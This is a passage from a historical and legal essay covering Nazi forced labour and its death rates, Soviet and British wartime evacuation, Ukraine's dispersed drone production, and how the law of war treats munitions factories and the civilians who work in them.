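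Employers had a good deal of discretion, especially over food. Spoerer finds that small employers generally treated foreigners better than large ones, because a farmer knew the people who worked for him. Most Poles worked on farms and could eat there, while most Soviet civilians worked in industry and went hungry. Late in 1944, representatives of chemical firms in Upper Silesia concluded that food, not money, made concentration camp prisoners work harder. They planned to give the best workers more, which would have left the weaker prisoners with less, but the Soviet army arrived soon afterwards.

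### The Soviet prisoners of 1941

German forces captured about 3.3 million Soviet soldiers in the second half of 1941, while mines and factories at home were short of workers. The leadership had ruled out using Soviet workers in Germany, on racial and security grounds and because it expected to win the war without them. The army left the prisoners in huge camps behind the front, where, according to Spoerer, it let 2 million starve to death within a few months. The army had shown in 1940 that it could move large numbers of captives when it wanted to, taking more than 2 million French and Belgian prisoners to Germany without difficulty, although the distances were much shorter.

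In the autumn of 1941, with the advance slowing and mining companies asking for workers, Hitler agreed to employ Soviet prisoners in Germany. By then most of those captured that year were dead or too weak to work. Only 160,000 prisoners had started work in Germany by March 1942. Sauckel's deportations of Soviet civilians were partly an attempt to replace the prisoners whom the army had allowed to die.

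Soviet prisoners' chances of survival improved once Germany needed them. Germany captured almost 5.7 million Soviet soldiers during the war, and about 3.5 million of them died. If 2 million died in the first months, then about 1.5 million of the other 3.7 million died later, after the regime had decided that it needed them. That is roughly 40%, compared with 60% of the men captured in 1941. The later deaths were also spread over more than three years, so the monthly death rate fell much further than these percentages suggest. The new policy was not the only cause. The men who had lived through the first winter may have been the strongest, and the army had fewer new prisoners to feed.

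### Who survived

In *The compensation of Nazi Germany's forced labourers*, Spoerer and Fleischhacker (2002) combined Nazi labour records with post-war population data for 20 countries to estimate how many victims were still alive. From this kind of evidence, Spoerer concludes that about 2.5 million of the 13.5 million foreigners died. Most of the dead were Soviet prisoners of war or concentration camp prisoners. Soviet civilian workers were much more likely to survive than he had expected, but they still died at about six times the rate of German workers of the same age.

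| Group | Share who died |
|---|---|
| German workers of the same age | just under 2% |
| Soviet civilian workers, excluding those sent to concentration camps | about 10% |
| Soviet prisoners of war | about 60% |
| Concentration camp prisoners working for the chemical company IG Farben at Monowitz, part of Auschwitz | 66 to 86% |

These groups spent different lengths of time in Germany, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Civilian workers from western Europe and Poland died at lower rates than Soviet civilians.

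French and Dutch skilled workers were supposed to receive the same pay and rations as Germans. They earned 40 to 50 marks a week, while a Polish or Soviet worker might have only a few marks left after deductions. Skill explains only part of this difference. The Nazis ranked peoples by race, with northern and western Europeans well above Slavs, and the rules on food and wages followed that ranking, so an experienced Ukrainian fitter had fewer rights than an unskilled Dutch labourer.

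The regime's interest in workers also did not extend to their children. At first it sent pregnant Polish and Soviet women home, but it stopped in late 1942 because it suspected some of getting pregnant to be sent back. After that, officials urged or forced many to have abortions. Other women gave birth and soon returned to work, leaving their babies in special homes that often did not have enough milk. Reportedly, between a quarter and a half of these babies died, although nobody has counted them systematically.

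Concentration camps offer a better way to separate the effect of skills from that of nationality, because prisoners of the same nationality did very different jobs. The SS, which ran the camps, hired prisoners out to firms from 1942. A firm paid the state four marks a day for a woman or an unskilled man and six for a skilled man. Because the firm had not bought the prisoners, it lost nothing when an unskilled labourer died, as long as the SS sent another. Spoerer therefore hesitates to call these prisoners slaves, since slave owners usually had a financial interest in keeping their slaves alive.

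IG Farben's terms at Monowitz made this worse. No more than 5% of the prisoners could be off sick, and the company did not have to pay for anyone who was ill for more than 21 days. It sent sick prisoners back to the main camp at Auschwitz, where the SS murdered many of them, and received healthier ones in exchange. Of about 35,000 prisoners who worked there, between 23,000 and 30,000 died.

Prisoners on building sites usually lived only a few months. Those in production had markedly lower death rates. They worked indoors, and firms were less willing to lose them because even simple tasks took several weeks of training. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the better the prisoner's chance of survival. But many skilled prisoners still died, sometimes because the SS had put them to work carrying cement.

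### The Mittelwerk rocket factory

The Mittelwerk was an underground factory in the Harz mountains that made V-2 rockets and V-1 flying bombs. In August 1943 the regime decided to build rockets underground, out of reach of Allied bombers, using concentration camp prisoners. The prisoners first had to enlarge the tunnels. They worked twelve-hour shifts and slept underground, and some did not go outside for months. Thousands died of hunger, disease and violence that autumn and winter.

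Deaths fell in 1944, after the prisoners finished building barracks above ground and started assembling rockets. Assembly workers were harder to replace than tunnellers, but they also had daylight, beds and cleaner air, so it is difficult to tell how much being hard to replace protected them. The SS kept sending prisoners to dig new tunnels nearby, and many of them died. Deaths rose sharply again in early 1945, when trains brought starving prisoners from camps farther east. The factory's prisoners came from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp. About 60,000 people passed through the camp and its subcamps, and about a third of them died.

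Some of the prisoners sabotaged the rockets, at the risk of hanging. Many V-2s missed their targets or broke up in flight, but the design was new and its makers had rushed it into production, so nobody knows how many of these failures the prisoners caused.

### Workers the regime wanted to kill

In the summer of 1941 about 50,000 German Jews worked in the arms industry. Their jobs delayed their deportation, but officials justified deporting them by saying that Poles and Ukrainians could replace them. On 27 February 1943 the police seized Jewish arms workers at their workplaces in Berlin, and foreign civilians took over their jobs. In the following weeks the first transports of these workers brought 2,757 people to Auschwitz, where the SS killed 1,689 of them immediately.

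Sauckel's success in finding workers made other workers easier to replace. Herbert thinks it also reduced the pressure on the SS to keep its prisoners alive for work. In the second half of 1942, while trains were bringing in tens of thousands of Soviet civilians each week, 57,503 of the 95,000 registered concentration camp prisoners died.

The SS sometimes killed Jewish workers even when it had nobody to replace them. In March 1943 it set up a company, East Industries, to run labour camps that made arms in occupied Poland. Output had risen by the autumn, but the SS took all 17,000 of the company's Jewish workers out of the factories and shot them near Lublin. The SS had reason to fear an uprising, since Jewish prisoners had recently revolted at the death camps of Treblinka and Sobibór. But Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had already ordered in July 1942 that workers important to arms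 production should live only "for the moment".

The policy changed in 1944, after the regime had murdered most of the Jews within its reach and few new workers were arriving from the east. Hitler agreed to bring about 100,000 Hungarian Jews to Germany to build bunkers and underground factories. Of about 458,000 people deported from Hungary to Auschwitz that year, the SS killed about 350,000 on arrival and selected 108,000 for work. The labour shortage saved those selected from the gas chambers for a time, but many later died on the building sites.

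Most employers accepted replacements for their Jewish workers, but a few protected theirs by exaggerating how important they were. Oskar Schindler and Berthold Beitz, who both ran businesses in occupied Poland, told the SS that they needed their trained workers to keep production going. This worked because the SS could not easily check the claim and because both men were willing to take risks.

### Living beside the targets

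Allied air raids also endangered deported workers. Their camps were often on or near factory grounds, and they could not leave for the countryside as many Germans did. After raids, town authorities sent foreign workers and camp prisoners to clear rubble, sometimes with unexploded bombs still in it. Former forced labourers told interviewers that fear of air raids was one of their strongest memories of Germany, along with hunger, cold and racial discrimination.

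Officials gave Germans priority in public shelters and often refused entry to Polish and Soviet workers, who had to use trenches at their camps or stay in their barracks. Western Europeans had a better chance of getting in, at least when there was room. The rules varied from town to town, and some firms let foreigners use the factory shelter. A Soviet woman making shells could be refused shelter even if she was as important to the plant as the German working beside her.

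Some attacks killed more foreigners than Germans. In May 1943 the RAF breached the Möhne dam, which supplied water to the Ruhr. The flood killed more than a thousand foreign workers and prisoners of war, including several hundred Soviet women in a camp at Neheim, just below the dam. Three months later, bombs meant for the homes of the Peenemünde rocket engineers fell on a camp for foreign labourers, killing hundreds of people but very few of the leading engineers. In April 1945, just before American troops reached the area, British bombers hit the barracks in Nordhausen where the SS had left sick prisoners from Mittelbau-Dora, killing hundreds of them.

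After the war, many forced labourers were accused of collaborating with the Germans when they returned home, especially in the Soviet Union. Having worked for the enemy was enough to make them suspect, even though they had had no choice.

### The victors take the specialists

The Allies treated German weapons specialists very differently. American troops reached the Mittelwerk in April 1945 and shipped home parts for about a hundred V-2s before handing the region over to Soviet forces in July. Wernher von Braun, who had led the rocket's development, surrendered to the Americans with many of his colleagues. Under the programme later known as Paperclip, the United States brought in roughly 1,600 German and Austrian specialists over the following years. It wanted to use their knowledge for its own weapons and to keep them from working for the Soviet Union.

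Arthur Rudolph, who had managed rocket production at the Mittelwerk, was among those who went to America. He later managed the development of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. In 1984 he gave up his American citizenship and left the country to avoid prosecution over his treatment of the prisoners.

The Soviet Union at first employed German specialists in its own zone of Germany, where American and British recruiters could still try to lure them away. On 22 October 1946 Soviet soldiers woke more than 2,000 of them before dawn and put them on trains to the Soviet Union, most with their families. Six days earlier the Allies had hanged Sauckel at Nuremberg, after a court that included Soviet judges convicted him of deporting workers to Germany.

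The specialists generally received better pay and food than most Soviet citizens, and nobody tried to work them to death, but they could not leave. Helmut Gröttrup, a former assistant to von Braun, led a group of rocket engineers, many of whom lived on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. Soviet engineers studied the group's proposals but kept the Germans away from the most advanced Soviet designs. Once the Soviet engineers had learned what they could, the Germans had little left to do, and the Soviet Union let most of them go home during the 1950s.

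## Moving factories and workers out of reach

As Germany captured Soviet workers, the Soviet government tried to evacuate others before the Germans could capture them. In the second half of 1941, it moved whole factories east by train, beyond the reach of German tanks and most German bombers. Britain evacuated children from its cities but left its workers there. Germany later broke up its large aircraft plants and dispersed the parts. Ukraine has relocated and dispersed its factories since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

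### The Soviet evacuation

Since the mid-1920s, Soviet planners had been listing border factories to move in case of war, according to the Stockholm School of Economics policy brief *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*. But the war plans of 1941 assumed the army would stop an invader at the frontier. Stalin also feared that planning a retreat would encourage defeatism, as Kristen Edwards explains in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*. Officials had to improvise the evacuation when Germany invaded on 22 June.

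According to the economic historian Mark Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2009), on the second day of the war Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals, the mountains between European Russia and Siberia. On the third day he ordered the evacuation of a mill in Mariupol that rolled tank armour, and the government set up an Evacuation Council, which decided which factories would move and to which cities.

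A decree of 27 June gave priority to the most important machines, scarce metals, fuel and grain, and to skilled workers and engineers travelling with their factories, young people fit for the army, and senior officials. The historian Rebecca Manley writes that the government wanted both to save its citizens' lives and to keep "human resources" out of German hands. Influence also helped people leave. Before the government began evacuating Kursk, the manager of an alcohol trust there got illegal travel papers and drove his family east in a company car with 425 kilograms of petrol.

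More than 1,500 enterprises moved by the end of the year, nearly half of them to the Urals, and Harrison estimates that they held up to an eighth of Soviet industry's assets. Manley puts the number of people evacuated by the autumn of 1942 at about 16.5 million, but records are poor and other estimates run as high as 25 million. In *The USSR Home Front and World War II*, a review of two books, Michael Haynes reports that about 85 million people had lived in the areas Germany occupied at some point. Even if 25 million people were evacuated, all of them from those areas, at least 70% of the residents were not. Stalin had ordered the destruction of any plant and stocks that could not be moved, so those who stayed also lost many of their workplaces. Sauckel's recruiters took their Soviet workers from this population.

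### When to stop production and leave

Moving a tank factory too early deprived the army of tanks it needed at once, but waiting too long risked losing everything. A. Y. Ermolov (2010) examines how several plants faced this decision in *Эвакуация предприятий советской танковой промышленности в 1941 г* ("The Evacuation of Soviet Tank Industry Enterprises in 1941").

The best-run move began early, on 5 July, when the government ordered the Kirov factory's diesel engine workshop to Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Each train carried all the equipment of one section of the workshop, and 3,260 employees went with about 6,000 relatives. The last of the 16 trains left on 23 July, and all had arrived by mid-August. Even so, the new plant made only 204 of the 500 engines planned for that year.

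The rest of the Kirov factory kept working until 26 August, when the government ordered its tank production moved out of Leningrad. Three days later the Germans cut the last railway line from the city. Machines and people then had to leave across Lake Ladoga, and the government assigned transport aircraft to fly out 10,500 workers from the Kirov factory and other plants. Those workers escaped the famine, though some of their colleagues and machines stayed until the siege ended.

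The government tried to avoid a break in production in Kharkov, in eastern Ukraine. Under its plan of 12 September, half the machines and staff of the tank plants there and in Mariupol would leave, and the other half would keep working until the first had restarted in the east. Plant No. 183, which made the T-34 tank, was to go on building at least seven a day. The planners worked out that the four main plants needed 14,090 railway wagons, and they ordered housing for 40,000 people at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals.

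As the Germans advanced, the government abandoned the two-stage plan on 4 October and ordered everything out by the 15th. The Germans captured Mariupol on 8 October, two days before the first half of its works was due to leave, and entered Kharkov on the 25th. Plant No. 183 evacuated 2,721 pieces of equipment but only 2,859 of the roughly 18,000 workers it had employed in 1940. About two in five of its engineers and technicians went. The managers at Nizhny Tagil made up some of the shortfall with workers from half a dozen other places, including 900 conscripted labourers from Moscow.

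Recovery times varied widely. Harrison writes that the Kharkov tractor factory was delivering tanks again seven weeks after it left in October. He may mean Plant No. 183, since the plan was to split the tractor factory's machines among five other sites. Chelyabinsk, where the Kirov factory moved, built 514 tanks in 1941, helped by having prepared to make them before the war. Another Leningrad tank plant, No. 174, moved to Chkalov and had not finished unloading when the government merged it with a factory in Omsk. The combined plant began making tanks in June 1942, and that December it built 110 of the 250 planned.

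Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Soviet economic planning, wrote after the war that industrial output had fallen by more than half between June and November 1941. Aircraft factories delivered less than a third as many aircraft in November as in September. Some of the lost production was gone for good because Germany held the territory, and the rest was missing while machines were on trains or waiting outside for workshops to be finished. The worst months came during the German advance on Moscow.

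### Railways, dugouts and spoons

The evacuation competed with the army for trains. In July it used almost half of the country's railway wagons, and by 20 November 914,380 wagons had gone east with machines, materials and people, according to Manley. Troop trains had priority, so evacuation trains sometimes waited in sidings for days. Wagons sent deep into Siberia also took longer to return. German aircraft bombed the trains, and people changing trains at Stalingrad waited at least two weeks. In late November officials found 200,000 evacuees there, in the stations, the streets and the stadium.

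Housing in the east was no better prepared. By the end of February 1942 Nizhny Tagil had built new housing for 20,000 people instead of 40,000. More than half the floor space was in dugouts, and many of the barracks had no insulation or plaster. In spring the dugouts flooded, and some of the workers ran away. Kamensk-Uralsky doubled to 100,000 people within weeks, although it had no sewage system, and residents could visit the bathhouse only once every 37 days. A factory in Chapaevsk, a town near the Volga, had 40 spoons for 1,400 workers.

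Industrial evacuees still did better than the rest. Edwards finds that they received larger rations, better housing and better medical care, while other evacuees, who were mostly women, children and old people, waited for days or weeks in railway stations. Many of these other evacuees died of malnutrition and exposure.

The shortage of workers lasted longer than the shortage of buildings. Builders could put walls around machines that were already running. In Chelyabinsk, a crew slept beside a giant press and installed it within a fortnight, a job that normally took at least four months. But some factories that had moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. The government drafted people for industry and many fled, so by one estimate that Haynes quotes, the economy received little more than half of the people called up in 1943.

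The historians Wendy Goldman and Donald Filtzer call the move east the "single most significant factor in the Soviet victory", according to Library Journal's review of their book, *Fortress Dark and Stern*. Soviet factories built nearly 25,000 tanks in 1942, several times as many as Germany, and many of them came from evacuated plants. But the evacuation succeeded partly because Nizhny Tagil and Chelyabinsk already had huge factories from the 1930s, with their own foundries, power and some housing. Ermolov thinks that placing evacuated plants inside them was the best part of the plan.

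The government kept arms production going by taking labour, food and power from the rest of the economy. Harrison (1998) describes a civilian economy close to collapse in 1942, when output of steel and fuel fell as steeply as output of consumer goods. Moving the arms factories could not replace the farms, mines and power stations that Germany had captured, and it made the strain worse by crowding industry into regions that lacked transport and power.

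### Britain's children and Germany's scattered factories

Britain faced bombers but no invading army, so its workers could stay near their factories as long as enough of them survived and kept coming to work. In 1938 a committee under Sir John Anderson recommended evacuating many people from the industrial towns but insisted that production there had to continue. The government therefore focused on evacuating people the factories did not need. In the first days of September 1939 nearly 1.5 million people left the cities, most of them schoolchildren, or mothers with children under five. More than half had gone home by January because no heavy raids had come, and more children left the cities when the bombing began.

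The policy probably saved many lives. German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians during the war. Fewer than 8,000 of them were under 16, although that age group made up more than a fifth of the population. The parents who stayed in the cities were at greater risk because their work was needed there.

Some British factories dispersed their production. In September 1940 German bombers wrecked the Supermarine works in Southampton, which built Spitfire fighters, and killed about a hundred people. The company moved its machines into garages, laundries and bus depots across southern England. That kept production going, but it put parts of an aircraft factory on ordinary streets. Britain never dispersed all its production, and more than half of its Spitfires came from one large plant near Birmingham.

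Germany dispersed its factories on a much larger scale after American and British bombers attacked its aircraft industry in February 1944. A new committee called the Fighter Staff planned to split 27 aircraft complexes into more than 700 smaller plants. Managers put machines in mines, tunnels and forest clearings, and often used concentration camp prisoners to prepare the sites, as at the Mittelwerk. Production of single-engine fighters rose to about 3,000 a month by September, roughly double the figure before the February raids. Part of the increase came from longer hours and a decision to build fewer bombers.

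Every small plant needed its own tools, foremen and stocks of parts, which a big factory could have shared. Trains also had to bring together wings and fuselages made in different towns, and from the autumn of 1944 Allied bombers were destroying the railways. Fighter production fell as deliveries became slower and less certain. Bombing a few assembly halls could no longer wreck the industry, but hundreds of workshops now depended on the same marshalling yards, which the Allies could bomb.

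Fuel production was harder to disperse. A plant that turned coal into petrol needed high-pressure vessels, large amounts of gas and water, and miles of pipes, so it could not be split among barns and tunnels. In May 1944 Hitler put Edmund Geilenberg, an armaments manager, in charge of repairing the oil plants and building smaller, hidden ones. He had up to 350,000 workers, many of them foreigners and prisoners. They repaired damaged plants quickly, but bombers often hit the plants again soon afterward, and the new underground plants produced very little before the war ended.

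### Ukraine since 2022

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government offered to move businesses from threatened regions to western Ukraine. It paid for transport, mostly by rail, and helped firms find premises and staff housing. By the summer of 2023, according to the economy ministry, about 840 enterprises had moved and about 670 of them were working again. The Lviv region, near the Polish border, received the most. Other firms moved without state help.

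Most of these companies were far smaller than the plants of 1941, and one with a few lathes could fit them on a lorry. Ukraine could not move its steelworks. In April 2022 Russia captured the Ilyich works in Mariupol, whose armour the Soviet tank plants had relied on in 1941. As in the Urals, firms often found it harder to bring their employees than their machines, because people had homes and relatives to stay for, and the army was calling up men of working age. The government lets companies it classes as critical keep some of their staff out of the army, and arms makers can usually keep more.

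Ukraine, all of which is within range of Russian missiles, has dispersed its drone production more thoroughly. In 2024 the defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. In early 2025 it expected to buy about 4.5 million that year. By then Ukraine had some 500 drone makers, many of which split their work among several secret sites so that one missile would not stop production. Fire Point, which builds long-range drones, spread its manufacturing over dozens of sites. Russia concentrated much of its long-range drone production at one large site in Tatarstan, which Ukrainian drones have attacked.

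Small drones suit dispersed production. A worker can assemble one at a desk with a soldering iron, mostly from standard parts, and a van can carry hundreds of them. Plant No. 183, by comparison, needed thousands of wagons for its move. Dispersal still raises costs, because each workshop needs generators, testing equipment and quality inspectors, and companies have to buy and build in smaller batches. The production of explosives and rocket motors is harder to split up safely. In 2025 Fire Point announced plans to make rocket fuel in Denmark, where Russia could not bomb the plant without attacking a member of NATO.

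The search for cover has also brought weapons production into homes. Since 2024, volunteer groups have taught thousands of Ukrainians to assemble small drones at home, and engineers test them before they go to the army. These volunteers make only a small part of the country's drones. American airmen claimed in 1945 that Japanese homes were being used for war production, and a similar claim about Ukraine would be partly true. Neighbours in the same block of flats may not know that drones are being made there.

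## What the law of war says about munitions workers

When a volunteer in Kyiv builds an attack drone at her kitchen table, her flat could become a lawful target under the law of war. She usually does not become one herself, although an attack on the flat might lawfully kill her. Likewise, an attacker may be free to destroy a shell factory but have no right to shoot its workers on their way home.

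### Which workplaces an attacker may strike

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977). Article 48 requires the warring sides to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 classes an object as civilian unless it passes two tests. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

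Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions had 174 parties in June 2024, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024). Russia and Ukraine are among them. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed, according to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. These states still have to follow many of the same rules, because the duty to distinguish and the definition of a military objective are also part of customary law, which binds every state. The American military's manual accepts the definition.

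A working shell factory easily passes both tests, but an idle one may not. Most Japanese refineries had run out of oil by 1945. Under today's law, a commander who knew that a refinery had no oil, and had no reason to expect more, would struggle to name a definite advantage in destroying it.

Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), a primer on these rules, stresses that an attacker must assess each object separately. An attacker may not declare a country's whole energy sector or transport network a military objective. If a factory has several buildings, only those that serve the armed forces qualify. But if soldiers store equipment in one corner of a warehouse, most lawyers treat the whole warehouse as the target.

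Article 51 also forbids an attacker to bomb a city as if the separate military targets in it were a single one. That would rule out the British area raids and invalidate the American argument about Japanese home workshops. A planner who believed such workshops were vital would have to find and attack the individual houses that contained them. If the planner was unsure whether a house was helping the enemy's forces, Article 52 would require a presumption that it was not.

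Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker may target a workshop that could make weapons but has not yet done so. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy at West Point, discuss 3D printers, which can switch from phone cases to drone frames when the owner loads a different file. They think that in a war where production is dispersed and adaptable, this potential could make a printer a military objective before anyone has used it for the war. They add that an attacker must still show, not presume, that the printer contributes to military action and that attacking it would bring a definite advantage. Under a stricter reading in Just Security, the attacker needs reliable evidence that the enemy intends to use an object for military purposes, and the mere possibility of converting it is not enough. The stricter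 reading seems safer for countries like Ukraine that have scattered their arms production, since almost any engineering shop there could make drone parts.

Many workplaces serve both soldiers and civilians. Commentators call them dual-use objects, but the law has no such category. A power station that supplies a military command post can be a lawful target even if nearly all of its electricity goes to homes. In *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (2025), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Mara Revkin and the journalist Azmat Khan argue that this approach has left more and more of the things civilians depend on open to attack. They draw on American strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. The approach also exposes the people who work at these sites, who may not know that they supply the military.

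### Which workers an attacker may target

Under Article 50, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces is a civilian, and people whose status is in doubt count as civilians. The protocol therefore has no class between civilian and combatant, which is where J. M. Spaight placed munitions workers. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the protocol does not define a direct part.

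Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC held meetings of 40 to 50 legal experts to work out a definition. They did not reach a unanimous view, so in 2009 the organisation published its own recommendations, ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. This is the threshold of harm.
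2. It causes that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. This is direct causation.
3. Its design is to cause the harm in support of one side in the conflict and to the detriment of another. This is the belligerent nexus, or connection to the fighting.

Refugees who block a road an army needs may cause serious military harm, but their act lacks a belligerent nexus because they are only trying to escape. Civilians who block the same road to help one side's troops withdraw do meet that requirement. Refusing to help an army does not reach the threshold of harm, whatever the reason, so a worker who walks out of a shell factory is not attacking her own country's forces.

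For munitions workers, direct causation matters most. The ICRC does not treat a contribution as direct merely because it is indispensable, as making shells is. Making weapons builds up an army's capacity to do harm, but other people decide when and where to use them. By contrast, one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part in it even if it would have succeeded without him.

The ICRC chose this narrow test because a wider one, such as "materially facilitating harm", would cover the entire war effort and remove protection from much of the population. Its older commentary on the protocol accepts Douhet's premise that the whole population takes some part in a modern war, but denies that this makes them combatants.

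A woman filling shells in a factory therefore keeps her protection from direct attack, as the experts generally agreed. A sniper may not shoot her through the factory window, although an aircraft may bomb the factory with her inside. Walzer would have let an attacker strike her at work but not at home, whereas modern law protects her from direct attack in both places. It would forbid a raid like the RAF's on the homes of the Peenemünde rocket engineers, at least so far as the engineers were civilians.

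A civilian who drives ammunition to guns firing at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, because the delivery is part of a particular combat operation. The gun crews also depend on the worker who filled the shells, but her work is not part of that operation. The driver regains his protection once he has finished the delivery and withdrawn. If he drives the same load from the factory to a distant port, he keeps his protection throughout. The truck is a military objective on both journeys, so an enemy may attack it, but the ICRC's *Direct participation in hostilities*, a shorter guide to the test, explains that the enemy may not target the driver on the port road separately from his truck.

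A weapons designer usually has the same protection from direct attack as a factory worker, because the ICRC classes scientific research and design as indirect participation in hostilities. Some experts doubted whether this protection would extend to someone whose knowledge might decide a war, such as a nuclear weapons specialist during the Second World War.

These rules do not take into account the moral questions that McMahan considers most important. A worker's protection does not depend on whether her country started the war, whether she supports it or how much she knows about it. Coercion also makes little difference. A conscripted shell-filler has the same protection as a volunteer, and a civilian forced by an army to take part in the fighting may still lose protection. However, a driver who does not know that his van contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection.

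The ICRC's test does not bind states. Courts have cited it, but states and experts still disagree about parts of it (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025, *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*). The United States prefers a looser method, set out in the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which involves weighing the circumstances of each case instead of requiring all three conditions (Krebsbach, 2017, *Totality of the Circumstances*).

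The two methods give the same answer for most munitions workers. Under the American manual, working in a munitions factory far from military operations is not direct participation in hostilities. The methods can differ for workers closer to the fighting, because the manual treats assembling weapons near the time or place of their use as direct participation. The ICRC's experts disagreed about whether people who build improvised bombs or missiles for armed groups are participating directly.

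The volunteer in Kyiv resembles a factory worker because engineers test her drone before a soldier receives it and nobody has yet chosen its target. A civilian a few miles behind the front who fits explosives to drones for that night's attack is much more like the ammunition driver.

### How workers count when the factory is the target

An attack on a munitions factory can be lawful even if it kills workers who may not be targeted themselves. Article 51's proportionality rule forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol does not specify how many deaths would be justified to deprive the enemy of a given number of shells.

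Suppose a factory makes a tenth of an enemy's shells and has 300 people on each weekday shift. A commander who wants to bomb it on a Tuesday must weigh the workers' likely deaths against the effect on the enemy's artillery. He must also take feasible precautions, so if only 20 guards are there on Sundays and a Sunday raid would do the same damage, he should wait. He should also consider whether hitting the transformer outside would stop production. If the transformer also supplied a hospital, he would have to weigh the foreseeable harm from a power cut there.

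Ukraine's attack on two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, in July 2026 shows what the calculation involves. The drones killed eight warehouse employees. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the company was supplying components for drones and navigation equipment, a claim outsiders cannot check. Just Security concludes that the warehouses would be military objectives if they regularly passed such parts to military users, but not if they merely stocked ordinary electronics that someone might later put in a drone. Even if Zelensky was right, the eight employees were still civilians, and Ukraine had to count them in the calculation. The primer suggests that Ukraine may have struck in the early morning because fewer people would have been at work.

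Some American lawyers have argued that workers in a military target should count for less than other civilians, or not at all. W. Hays Parks, a longtime lawyer in the US defence establishment, argued in 1990 that civilians who take such jobs accept the risk. Under the first edition of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015, the deaths of certain people employed in or on military objectives would not make an attack disproportionate. The department changed this in December 2016 and now instructs commanders to consider these workers.

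The original position has some merit, because a worker at an explosives plant in wartime knows that the enemy wants to destroy it, unlike a child who lives across the road. But many munitions workers did not choose their jobs. Under the assumption-of-risk argument, a paid manager at the Mittelwerk would count for less than someone living nearby, but the prisoners who built the rockets should count in full, and a bomber crew could not target the managers without hitting the prisoners. The protocol's text also makes no distinction between civilians in a factory and civilians outside it. Counting workers for less would implicitly bring back much of Spaight's intermediate class.

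The dispute probably matters little for a large shell plant, since a commander could often justify many deaths to destroy it. It matters more for a small depot or repair shop, where the staff may be the only civilians at risk. If their deaths don't count, this rule gives the attacker no reason to spare them.

An attacker would undermine the workers' protection by counting their deaths as a benefit on the grounds that experienced staff are hard to replace. If the law forbids killing them to slow production, the resulting slowdown cannot help to justify the attack. Under Article 51, the workers' houses around a war plant and the people in them would be a reason against attacking it, although James Conant thought such houses made a plant a better target for an atomic bomb.

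### Objects that pay for a war

The United States considers a wider range of targets lawful than most other countries do. Its manual interprets military action to include an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, so oil that a country exports to pay for its army could be a lawful target. American lawyers have long pointed to the Civil War, when Union forces destroyed Southern cotton because its sale paid for Confederate arms. The United States applied similar reasoning when it bombed the Islamic State group's oil facilities and stores of cash.

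Most states and commentators reject this interpretation, as does Just Security. Nearly every business in a country at war pays taxes or earns foreign currency, so the argument could expose most of the economy to attack. The advantage is also uncertain, because a lost oil cargo affects the army only through world prices, the national budget and purchasing decisions. Attackers may also hope that economic damage will make the enemy negotiate. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission suggested that effective pressure to end a war is itself a military advantage. The primer rejects this because the protocol requires a military advantage, and a political, economic or psychological one is not enough. The law therefore permits the strategy Pape calls denial but not the one he calls punishment.

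The dispute is about objects, not people. The ICRC also uses the term "war-sustaining", for activities such as growing food and moving money, which it classes as indirect participation. The crew of an oil export terminal would therefore remain civilians under either view. But if the American view is right, an enemy may bomb the terminal while they are in it, provided the expected deaths are not excessive.

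Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil have revived the argument. On 16 June 2026, and again two days later, Ukrainian drones hit the Moscow refinery, which supplies about a third of the fuel for the capital and the surrounding region. A United Nations official implied in the Security Council that the refinery was a civilian object. Ukraine's representative answered that a refinery making fuel for tanks and combat aircraft was not. If the refinery does supply Russian forces, it is a military objective under the ordinary definition, and the war-sustaining argument is unnecessary.

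Ukraine has also attacked Primorsk and Ust-Luga, Baltic ports that export oil. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* (2026), Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army lawyer, rejects the ideas that exports are always protected and that their economic importance alone makes them lawful targets. He argues that an attacker must be able to link a particular facility to the enemy's military operations, which is easier when the enemy depends heavily on one source of money. The head of Ukraine's security service has claimed that oil extraction and refining account for about 90% of Russia's defence budget. Biggerstaff concludes that, on the public evidence, the legality of any strikes made only to deny Russia revenue is too close to call.

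Tracing the money may be harder than he allows, because money moves from civilian to military use even more easily than German flour did in the First World War. If Russia loses oil income, its government can cut pensions or borrow before it cuts spending on shells. Russia depends on oil so heavily that losing all of that income would eventually hurt the army, but destroying one terminal might not. Other facts could still make a port a lawful target. Russia has few alternatives to some of its oil facilities, so a port that exports fuel might also handle supplies for the army. As Ukraine destroys more refineries, Russia may also have to turn export facilities to military use. Ukraine would then need evidence of that use or of a plan for it, but would not have to rely on the revenue.

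## Killing scientists and engineers

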